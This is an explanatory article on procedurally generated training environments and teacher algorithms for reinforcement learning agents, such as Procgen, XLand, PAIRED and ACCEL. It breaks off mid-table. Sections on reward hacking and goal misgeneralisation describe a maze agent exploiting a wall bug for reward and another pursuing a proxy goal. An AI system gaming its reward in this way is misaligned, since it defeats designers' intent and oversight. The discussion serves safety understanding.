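# Procedurally generated environments for training AI agents: open-ended curricula and their safety implications

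## What a generated curriculum is and what is claimed for it

A procedurally generated environment is a simulated world that a program builds from rules and random numbers, so no designer has to place each wall or object by hand. AI researchers use these worlds to train agents, which are programs that choose actions. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a lot of practice, and if it practises in only a few worlds, it tends to memorise them. An agent's curriculum is the changing sequence or mix of worlds it trains on. In a generated curriculum, software produces the worlds and often also chooses which one comes next.

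Researchers hope that agents trained this way will cope with environments they have not seen before. The same training raises safety concerns because agents learn from whatever the software produces, including bugs and accidental regularities, and the software produces far more than anyone can inspect.

### Reinforcement learning in a maze

The training method is reinforcement learning, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as learning to make decisions by interacting with an environment. One such environment is Maze, a small video game. It is one of the 16 games in Procgen, a set of test environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The player is a mouse, and one piece of cheese is somewhere in the maze.

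The *state* is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next, namely the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The mouse's *actions* are to step up, down, left or right. The rules of the environment determine the next state from the current state and the action. A step into an open cell moves the mouse there, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. After each step the environment also returns a number, the *reward*. In the variant of the game described in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward is +10 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise, and the attempt ends at the goal or after 500 steps. Each attempt is an *episode*; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give "trips through a maze" as an example.

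The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In Procgen the agent observes a 64-by-64-pixel image, and a neural network uses the image to assign a probability to each possible move. At first the agent's moves are close to random. The training algorithm has no example routes to show the mouse, so it adjusts the network after each batch to make moves that led to reward more likely.

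The algorithm tries to increase the *return*, the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In a simplified 5-by-5 maze, *Colour versus Shape* reports that a trained agent needs 4 steps on average to reach a goal and a randomly moving one needs 96. With γ = 0.99, the same 10-point reward gives a return of about 9.6 after 4 steps and about 3.8 after 96, so discounting favours the shorter route.

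Cobbe and colleagues let an agent take 200 million steps in each game, which makes at least 400,000 trips if no trip lasts longer than 500 steps. The practical reason for having a program draw new mazes is that a mouse making every trip in the same maze could do well by memorising one string of moves, without learning anything about mazes.

### Levels, parameters and seeds

A designer can get many mazes out of one game by fixing the rules and leaving the layout open. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call the result an underspecified environment in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. It has free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles, and becomes playable only once a person or program sets them. A full setting of the parameters is usually written θ, and each θ gives one *level*. In the formal version that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts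 and colleagues (2025) use in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, θ determines where an episode can start and how the world responds to each action, while the possible actions stay the same on every level.

For a maze, θ might consist of a grid size, a cheese position and a *seed*, which is a number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" choices, and so the same maze. Procgen uses these choices to build its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm. The program starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. It then goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall if there is no path yet between the cells on either side. It stops when every cell is connected to every other, which leaves exactly one path between any two cells.

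These few lines of code can produce a very large number of mazes. There are 192 such mazes on a 3-by-3 grid, 100,352 on a 4-by-4 grid and 557,568,000 on a 5-by-5 grid, according to *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Viewing every 5-by-5 maze at one per second would take almost 18 years. Placing the cheese in any of the 24 cells where the mouse does not start raises the number of 5-by-5 levels above 13 billion. For a 10-by-15 grid, IBM Research's *Ponder This Challenge* (2025) gives about 1.3 × 10⁶⁶ mazes.

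Seeds and parameters both select levels, but parameters give the designer more control. Raising the grid size has a predictable effect, while changing the seed from 17 to 18 may produce an unrelated level. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to benchmarks that offer only seeds, because researchers cannot vary one factor at a time and so cannot say precisely what an agent has failed to learn. They recommend environments that combine seeds with parameters.

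### Generators and teachers

The software that produces levels is called the *generator*, and there are three main kinds. The oldest is a hand-written program, like the one behind Maze, whose author decides in advance what can vary and within what limits. The second is a learned *world model*, a neural network trained to predict how an environment responds to actions. A user describes a scene, and the network computes what an agent would see there, frame by frame. The third is a language model that writes code. It can produce the rules of a new environment and the test for whether the agent has succeeded, so it can create different games, whereas a maze program can only change the layout of one game.

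A separate method is needed to choose which of the generator's levels the agent meets. The simplest is *domain randomisation*, which draws θ at random from a fixed distribution throughout training, regardless of how the agent is doing. A *teacher* is an algorithm that shifts the distribution in response to the progress of the agent in training, the *student*. Dennis and colleagues called the general problem of doing this automatically *unsupervised environment design*.

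Their own experiment, in a grid world where the generator places blocks, a goal and the agent, shows why the choice of levels might matter. Randomly placed blocks hardly ever line up into walls, so an agent trained by domain randomisation sees many scattered blocks but few corridors. Such agents failed every trial on two human-designed layouts, a labyrinth and a maze. Agents trained on levels where a teacher placed the blocks succeeded in 40% of trials on the labyrinth and 18% on the maze. These success rates are low, but both groups' training levels were drawn from the same space of possible levels, and the difference came from which levels were chosen.

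Many teachers make that choice with the help of *regret*. Write V(π; θ) for the return that policy π collects on average on level θ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the regret of π on that level as the shortfall from the best policy:

regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose the only path to the cheese takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the best possible return is about 8.2. A student that takes 60 steps to arrive collects about 5.5, so its regret is 2.7. A student that never arrives has a regret of 8.2. If the generator has walled the cheese in completely, every policy collects zero, even the best, so regret is also zero. The main advantage of regret is that it gives a teacher no reason to choose impossible mazes, whereas a teacher that looked for low returns would settle on them. But the first term of the formula requires the best achievable return, which is unknown on most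 levels, so teachers in practice have to estimate it.

### Three claims in one phrase

In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a world model that turns a text prompt into a scene an agent can move through. In the announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote that world models make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". The company had made a weaker claim in December 2024, when it said the previous version "could enable" training in a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds" and named the shortage of rich and varied environments as the traditional bottleneck for more general agents (Google DeepMind, 2024). The abstract of the Genie 3 keynote at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later repeated the stronger wording.

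The phrase runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The simplest claim is that the supply of levels never runs out. This is easy to accept as a claim about number, and it predates world models. Procgen has an option for the number of levels, which users can set to 0 for "unlimited levels", according to the documentation of DI-engine, a software library for reinforcement learning. But the number of levels is a poor measure of variety, since all 10⁶⁶ mazes on the 10-by-15 grid require much the same skill. World models promise more variety because users can prompt for a canyon or a Greek temple, though the announcement also lists limits: a narrow range of actions, a few minutes of continuous interaction, and trouble modelling several independent agents at once.

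A generated world also needs a reward before it can serve as a training level, so an unlimited supply of worlds is not yet an unlimited supply of training levels. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3, like any other environment, has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates the consequences of the agent's actions. Maze comes with a rule that awards 10 points, but for a generated canyon someone still has to define success and build something that can recognise it.

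The word "curriculum" suggests that levels arrive in an order that helps the student, which a large supply of levels does not guarantee. Random draws can provide some of this order by chance. When Cobbe and colleagues enlarged the set of training levels, agents in many games did better even on the levels they trained on, which the researchers attributed to an "implicit curriculum" in the distribution of levels. Presumably a mouse that cannot yet solve a 25-by-25 maze can earn its first rewards in a 3-by-3 one. Random draws work much less well when useful levels are rare, as corridors are among random arrangements of blocks. The Genie 3 announcement describes no teacher, and the researchers chose the worlds and goals themselves.

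The claim that matters most in practice is *transfer*, meaning that skills learned in generated levels work elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues measure it with the generalisation gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels. A small gap alone proves little, since an agent that moves at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of zero. It also matters where the test levels come from. Procgen draws them from the same generator as the training levels, so success on them does not show that a robot trained in simulation will succeed in a warehouse, where it faces levels that no setting of θ described. The Genie 3 announcement describes an existing DeepMind agent, SIMA, pursuing goals inside Genie 3's worlds, as a check that the worlds would suit future training. It reports no agent that trained in those worlds and then performed better elsewhere.

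### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Even when all three claims hold, a high return can mislead in two ways that people often confuse. The maze illustrates the difference well.

Suppose a bug in the code that checks for walls lets a mouse slip through a wall by pushing against it at a certain angle. The mouse will eventually discover this by trial and error. On a 5-by-5 grid with the mouse and cheese in opposite corners, the intended path might take 20 steps, while the route through the walls takes 8. The shorter route raises the return from about 8.2 to 9.2, and the training algorithm strengthens the habit because it uses only returns. This is *reward hacking*, where an agent earns reward in a way the designers did not intend, through a flaw in the environment or in the reward. The mouse still reaches the cheese, but it has not learned to get through a maze, and its skill is useless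 in a building with solid walls.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in Procgen's Maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner. They rewarded it correctly for reaching the cheese, and it learned to do so reliably. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent still navigated well, but it went past the cheese to the upper right corner. They call this outcome *goal misgeneralisation*, a term they took from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. It means that an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Here, that *proxy goal* is "go to the corner". If the agent had got stuck against walls in the new mazes, that would have been an ordinary failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues consider such failures less dangerous, because an agent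 that competently pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that flounders.

The agent's "goal" is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour, and that pattern can be inconsistent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the upper right region, and found that it went towards the upper right corner in some mazes and towards the cheese in others.

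Choosing levels by regret has opposite effects on the two failures. In the maze with the bug, the best achievable return includes the shortcut, so a mouse that takes the shortcut has no regret and one that doesn't has a regret of about 1. A teacher guided by regret would therefore push the student towards the exploit. With the misplaced cheese, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a large regret on any level where the cheese is somewhere else. A teacher that searches for high regret would tend to select such levels, provided it can set the cheese's position.

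The two also differ in what an observer could notice during training. Someone who watched a replay of the first mouse would see it pass through a wall, whereas every training replay of the second shows it going efficiently to its cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state formally that training gives no signal against pursuing the proxy goal on a level where every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training on more mazes with the cheese in the corner would therefore not correct the second mouse.

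## Hand-written generators and how much variety agents need

More levels help a mouse that has only memorised its routes, but they would not correct one that has learned to run to the corner. Researchers have measured how many levels it takes to overcome memorisation, mostly with hand-written generators. These programs produce new levels with almost no computation, and their designers know exactly how the levels differ.

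### From a seed to a playable level

CoinRun is a simple running and jumping game that later became the first of the Procgen games. The player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the generator works.

The program starts from one of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) seeds. It first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences the later draws, which set how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear.

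A random arrangement can be impossible to complete, so generators usually include a safeguard. In Climber, another Procgen game, the program adds platforms one at a time and puts each within the player's reach, so a route must exist. In Heist, the player has to steal a gem from behind coloured locks. A key behind its own lock would make the level unsolvable, so the program places locks and keys under constraints that prevent this. Generators can also check the finished layout. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) generate floor plans for a small wheeled robot, and one of their programs finds the largest connected area of free floor and uses only that. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it.

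The last step is to compute what the agent observes. Procgen picks backgrounds and object pictures at random and draws the image. The simulator for the wheeled robot computes 1,200 laser distance readings instead. Appearance and layout can vary separately, so two levels may look different but require the same moves.

### Why agents memorise levels, and how many it takes to stop them

In the CoinRun experiment, each agent trained for 256 million steps. The agent that got a new level in every episode played about 2 million levels. If episodes are about as long on a set of only 100 levels, an agent plays each level about 20,000 times. With that much repetition, a neural network can learn to recognise each level and produce the right jumps for it. The training algorithm does not favour a general rule over this kind of memorisation, because both earn the same return on the training levels. As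 the set grows, each level comes up less often, and a habit that works on many levels, such as jumping when a saw is near, earns reward far more often than a move that suits only one.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unbounded set. They tested every agent on levels it had never seen, with no further training. They used a small network with three layers and a deeper one called IMPALA, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

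| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unbounded | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels was almost perfect on them but failed a third of new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network nearly closed this gap, while the small one was still 12 points short. With 500 levels, standard techniques against memorisation also narrowed the gap, and making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of them. The number of levels CoinRun requires therefore depends on the network and how it trains.

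Agents needed far more training levels to generalize in mazes. The mazes ranged from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25 cells, and the agent saw only the 9-by-9 patch around it, so it had to remember where it had been. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only with somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes.

More training levels can improve performance even after the gap between training and test scores has closed. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored about 16 on both. The researchers attributed this improvement to the implicit curriculum mentioned earlier.

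The Procgen experiments extended the test to 16 games and sets of up to 100,000 levels. Agents memorised small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent moved on when it succeeded and went back to the first level when it failed, much as in the older Atari games that researchers had long used as a benchmark. Agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to make progress, but tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

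Recent work suggests reading such gaps more cautiously. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games and compared their scores with those of random play on the same levels. In Heist, the agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels after 8 million steps, while random play averaged 3.15. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, well above random play, but did not change the score on unseen levels.

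Test scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. A tester can either draw actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari checked the code of eleven earlier projects that tested on unseen levels and found that all of them drew from the probabilities, nine without an explicit setting for it. Keshari's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher with a small computing budget, and it doesn't overturn the CoinRun result, since an agent that solves 98% of new levels is clearly not playing at random. But a gap is hard to interpret without the score for random play.

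### Changing the game as well as the level

In CoinRun the goal never changes. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D environment built at DeepMind in which a program generates both the world and the goal. To make a world, the program picks the size of a rectangular grid and fills it with ready-made tiles, following rules about which tiles can be neighbours. It then places up to three players and a set of cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. To make a goal, it joins simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding) with "and", "or" and "not". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earns a point for every time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 points.

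The researchers estimate that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts and that the relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. They held out 1,678 combinations of world and game and tested agents on each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, though this required only one point out of 900. A more informative result is its average of 585 points on 42 hand-designed tasks, which the researchers show is at least 65% of the best possible score.

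The hand-designed tasks included hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent had not met either game in training, but both consisted of familiar parts. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "see the opponent" and the hider's is "not see the opponent". The controls, physics and kinds of tile stayed the same. The result is good evidence that an agent can recombine what it has practised, but it is not evidence of skill outside XLand.

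DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand and trained an agent called AdA in it (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). The new version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and includes rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The program can hide these rules, so that the agent has to discover them by experimenting. AdA gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network does not change during the test.

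AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as fast as human players did, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a few tasks that the humans could solve. One of these, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object to move another. This situation is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had almost no practice at it even though more than 10⁴⁰ tasks were available.

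The team also tested whether more tasks help by comparing a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on unseen tasks, most clearly on those where the agents did worst, and the larger of two networks gained more from the larger pool. Task complexity also mattered. When two task distributions were equal in size but one was simpler, for example with flat instead of varied terrain, the simpler one could limit how much a larger network helped.

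The main agent never trained on most of its pool of 25 billion tasks. It trained for 100 billion steps, and each attempt at a task lasts at least 75 steps, so it made at most 1.3 billion attempts. Drawing tasks at random from such a pool also worked much worse than methods that choose tasks to suit the agent, such as replaying tasks on which it could still improve a lot.

Other researchers have written generators for very different worlds. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists gridworlds, video games, 3D worlds and physics engines. *Kinetix* (2024) generates physics-based control tasks, in which the agent must control moving bodies, not just find a route.

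### Randomised simulators for robots

A robot faces a harder test than a game agent, because no generator produced the room it works in. The way objects look and move in a simulator never quite matches reality. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave simulated objects random, deliberately unrealistic textures instead of trying to make the simulator more accurate. They reasoned that with enough variation in the simulator, the real world might appear to the network as one more variation. A network trained only on such images could locate real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene.

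*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal version of the argument. Let x be what matters for the task, such as an object's position, and e what does not, such as its texture. The simulator turns the two into an image o(x, e), and y is the correct answer for that image. Training minimises the average error over random draws of both:

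average over e and x of error(o(x, e), y)

If y depends only on x, the network does best by finding x in the image and ignoring e. A real object has a texture that wasn't in the training data, but the trained network no longer relies on texture.

The same argument does not apply as well to friction or weight, because the right grip for a robot hand depends on how slippery or heavy the object is. A policy without memory has to use a grip that works tolerably across the whole range, while one with memory can do better by adjusting to how the object responds to the first few movements.

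OpenAI used this approach to train a humanoid robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). The researchers trained the control policy entirely in simulation with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with little variation and widens the ranges as the policy improves, so that the policy faces the full difficulty only once it can learn from it. This greatly improved transfer to the real hand, and policies with memory showed clear signs of adapting to the conditions they met. The researchers also give part of the credit to a robot platform they built for the purpose.

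Researchers can also use measurements from the real robot to set the simulator's ranges. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes a method that compares a policy's behavior in simulation and in reality, then shifts the ranges step by step until the two match. This helps when a range is in the wrong place, but not when reality differs from the simulator in a way that no setting controls. If every simulated object is rigid, varying weight and friction will never produce a soft one, and a policy trained in that simulator may be unable to hold a sponge.

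### Many levels and real variety

The experiment by Jestel and colleagues separates the effect of the number of levels from the effect of their variety better than most. They wrote four generators for their wheeled robot. One scatters obstacles over open floor, one builds mazes, one builds irregular networks of passages, and one assembles tiles into warehouses, caverns and similar layouts. They trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four. Each policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps after every million. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new maps of each kind on which the robot reached its goal, averaged over three training runs.

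| Training maps | Open floor | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained on open floors had plenty of maps and solved nearly every new one of the same kind, so its generalisation gap in the usual sense would be close to zero. In mazes it crashed 97% of the time. Presumably it had learned to head for the goal and steer around obstacles, which doesn't work in corridors. More open floors would not have helped. The policy trained on all four kinds of map spent only a quarter of its episodes in mazes and did about as well there as the policy trained only on mazes.

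This still doesn't prove that the fifth policy would cope with any building, since all the test maps came from the same four programs. On a real robot, it reliably got through a cluttered arena but failed in the dead ends of a maze-like layout. In simulation, it had already run out of time on 19% of mazes, a sign of this weakness. By that stage the robot needed better information more than additional maps. A version with memory dealt with the real dead ends, and directions from a route planner raised average success in simulation from about 90% to 99%.

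The results also show that an "unlimited" number of levels from a hand-written generator doesn't mean unlimited variety. Each parameter multiplies the number of levels, whether or not it changes what the agent has to do. A maze program that paints each of 40 floor tiles in one of ten colours can produce 10⁴⁰ versions of a single maze, and the same moves solve all of them. Adding a parameter for locked doors would increase the number far less but teach the agent far more. All 4.3 billion CoinRun seeds put the coin at the far right, so they can't be used to tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Other researchers later moved the coin to test this.

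A generator's author therefore limits both what can vary and how often each variation appears. AdA's trouble with Spacer Tool is an example of the second limit, where a situation is possible but almost never occurs in training.

Changing the rules too can loosen the first limit. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write code that did this in Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon fighting. Their agents earned an average return 17% higher than agents trained with the best earlier method, and won some late-game fights that agents from earlier methods had never won. The language model also fitted each level to the agent's progress, so the gain does not measure the effect of variety alone. The levels are still limited, because the code runs on Craftax's fixed engine and every goal combines achievements already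 in the game.

*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) argues that generating diverse scenes without feedback from the agent is inefficient, because many of them may be too easy to teach it anything.

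## How a teacher chooses the next level

An agent learns by trial and error only if some of its attempts turn out better than others. When a mouse reaches the cheese on every attempt at a level, further practice can at most make it faster. Every attempt earns zero if it never reaches the cheese, so the rewards don't show which moves were good. The useful levels are between these extremes, and they change as the agent improves.

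A teacher needs a score to pick out useful levels. Most teachers use an estimate of regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the student's own. Using regret has good theoretical support, but the estimates turned out to be much less accurate than researchers had assumed.

### Why random and hostile teachers fail

As a student trained with domain randomisation improves, it spends more and more of its training on levels it has already mastered, while the levels it still needs may be very rare. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grid maze with a locked door and a key in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. In most random layouts, the student can treat the door as a wall and walk around it. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a small share of layouts, which are potentially the hardest to learn because the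 student has to fetch the key first.

Random levels can also be too hard. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to steer a simulated two-legged walker over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. An agent loses 100 points if the walker falls over. Agents trained on random terrain did poorly, and the researchers suspect that these agents learned to avoid falling instead of walking forward.

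At the other extreme, *minimax training* uses a hostile teacher, whose reward is the student's return with the sign reversed. The teacher therefore gets the most reward where the student does worst, and in a maze the surest way to achieve this is to wall in the goal. Agents that Dennis and colleagues trained this way for comparison solved 10% of trials on the human-designed labyrinth described earlier and none on the maze, far fewer than the agents whose teacher used regret.

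The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop, where the teacher pushed against the robot's joints. Dennis and colleagues at first limited the pushes to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit was gone, the minimax teacher made the task impossible, and the robot's return stayed at zero for the rest of training. A designer could keep a limit in place, but would have to find the right one for every new environment.

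### POET and PAIRED

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for the two-legged walker, uses a filter to avoid impossible levels. It maintains a set of terrains, each paired with an agent that trains on it, and creates new terrains by making small random changes to existing ones. POET tests its agents on each new terrain and keeps the terrain only if the return falls between 50 and 300, which rules out terrains that are too hard or too easy. It also gives a bonus to terrains whose parameters differ from those of earlier terrains, and it periodically moves agents between terrains.

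POET produced very difficult terrains along with agents that could cross them. But people chose its score limits of 50 and 300 using their knowledge of this game, and those limits wouldn't apply to a maze. Testing many agents on many terrains also takes a lot of computing power, and the resulting agents are specialists that may fail on each other's terrains.

Dennis and colleagues wanted a single capable agent and a filter that works in any environment. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks. The generator builds levels, the protagonist is the student, and the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels. One round of training goes as follows:

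1. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks are then updated.

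If the generator walls in the goal, both agents and the generator get zero reward. The generator gets a reward only for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the generator gets more for the easier of these levels. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 20 steps and the other in 60. With the 10-point reward and discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, the estimated regret is 8.2 for the short maze and 5.5 for the long one. Once the protagonist learns to solve the short maze, the generator has to build something harder.

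In the grid-world experiment, the paths in PAIRED's levels became longer during training, and the protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than agents with random or minimax teachers did. With the hopping robot, PAIRED's generator started under the same rising limit as the minimax teacher, but it kept the task possible after the limit was gone. The robot it trained also coped better with changes in weight and friction.

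### What minimax regret guarantees

PAIRED is an attempt to find a policy that satisfies the *minimax-regret* objective:

minimise over π the [maximum over θ of regret(π; θ)]

Under minimax regret, the best policy is the one whose highest regret on any level is as small as possible. Suppose one policy has regrets of 0, 0 and 5 on three levels, and another has a regret of 2 on each. The first has lower average regret, so domain randomisation would favour it. Minimax regret favours the second because its highest regret is 2 rather than 5.

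Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED reaches this objective under two conditions. Training must arrive at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the generator and antagonist must together be doing as well as they can against the protagonist. Without the second condition, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

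A further theorem shows that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level, including rare ones, if two conditions hold. The first is that some policy succeeds on all of these levels. The second is that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes and among failures.

The condition about the gap is easy to violate. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 500 steps, reaching the cheese earns between about 6.1 and 10 points. Successes differ by at most 3.9 points, which is less than the 6.1-point gap between the slowest success and failure, so the theorem applies. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the cheese on the last step earns only 0.07 points. A maze that takes 500 steps to solve then has a regret of at most 0.07, so a teacher has almost no reason to choose it, and a minimax-regret policy may fail it.

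The bigger problem is that the theorems assume training reaches an equilibrium, which it may never do. Neural networks that train against each other can cycle without converging, and the proofs don't cover a student whose training stops before that point.

### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it receives a reward only after placing the last block of a level. If a maze with 50 blocks earns a high reward, that reward doesn't identify which blocks mattered.

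*Prioritised level replay* (PLR), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, draws levels at random instead of learning to generate them. It scores each level after the student plays it and stores the highest-scoring ones. It later replays stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used for a while. In a variant called robust PLR, the student trains only on replayed levels, and the algorithm uses new levels only for scoring. This discards a lot of experience, but if the regret scores are accurate, robust PLR has the same guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED.

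PLR has no antagonist to compare the student with, so it relies on the student's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the student learns a value function V, which predicts the return it will collect from a given observation onwards. A common score is the *positive value loss*:

average over steps t of max(δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …, 0)

where δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and oₜ is the observation. The term δₜ measures how much better or worse a single step went than the student had predicted. The sum covers these differences from step t to the end of the episode, and λ (between 0 and 1) controls how much the later ones count. The score replaces negative sums with zero, so it is high when the student did better than it predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, another common score, takes the student's highest return so far on the level, subtracts the return predicted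 at each step, and averages the differences.

Random search works less well as levels get larger, because interesting layouts become rarer. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), developed by Parker-Holder and colleagues, combines PLR with the small random changes that POET uses. In mazes, it starts with empty rooms. After the student has trained on a stored level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, lets the student try the edited level, and stores that level if its positive value loss is high. Because edits build on earlier edits, the mazes become more complex even though ACCEL has no explicit rule for increasing complexity.

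ACCEL's agents solved 53% of test mazes of 51 by 51 cells, which were much larger than any training level. PLR's agents solved 25%, and agents trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On the walker, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as PLR. Its terrains became about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% of the training steps POET needed.

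Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that POET's specialists may cross terrain that ACCEL's single agent can't. On random terrains from the most difficult category, ACCEL's agent succeeded 12% of the time, against 1% for PLR. They also note that ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit to a level changes its regret only a little. The maze with the key may well break this assumption, since moving a single block can turn a door the agent didn't need into the only way through.

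### Five levels and three scores

A small example shows how an estimate of regret can be wrong. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, with no discounting, so a policy's average return is its success rate.

- **Easy:** a short corridor that the student always gets through.
- **Half-learned:** a maze the student solves half the time and could learn to solve every time.
- **Impossible:** a maze with the cheese walled in.
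- **Never yet solved:** a long maze that a good policy always solves and the student never has.
- **Coin-flip:** two identical doors, with the cheese behind a different one at random in each episode. Opening the wrong door ends the episode, so no policy can succeed more than half the time.

The table compares true regret with two scores a teacher can compute without knowing the best policy. The first is *learnability*, p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate. The second is the best return so far minus the average return, assuming the student has tried each level often enough to have won the coin-flip at least once.

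| Level | Student's success | Best possible success | True regret | Learnability | Best seen minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
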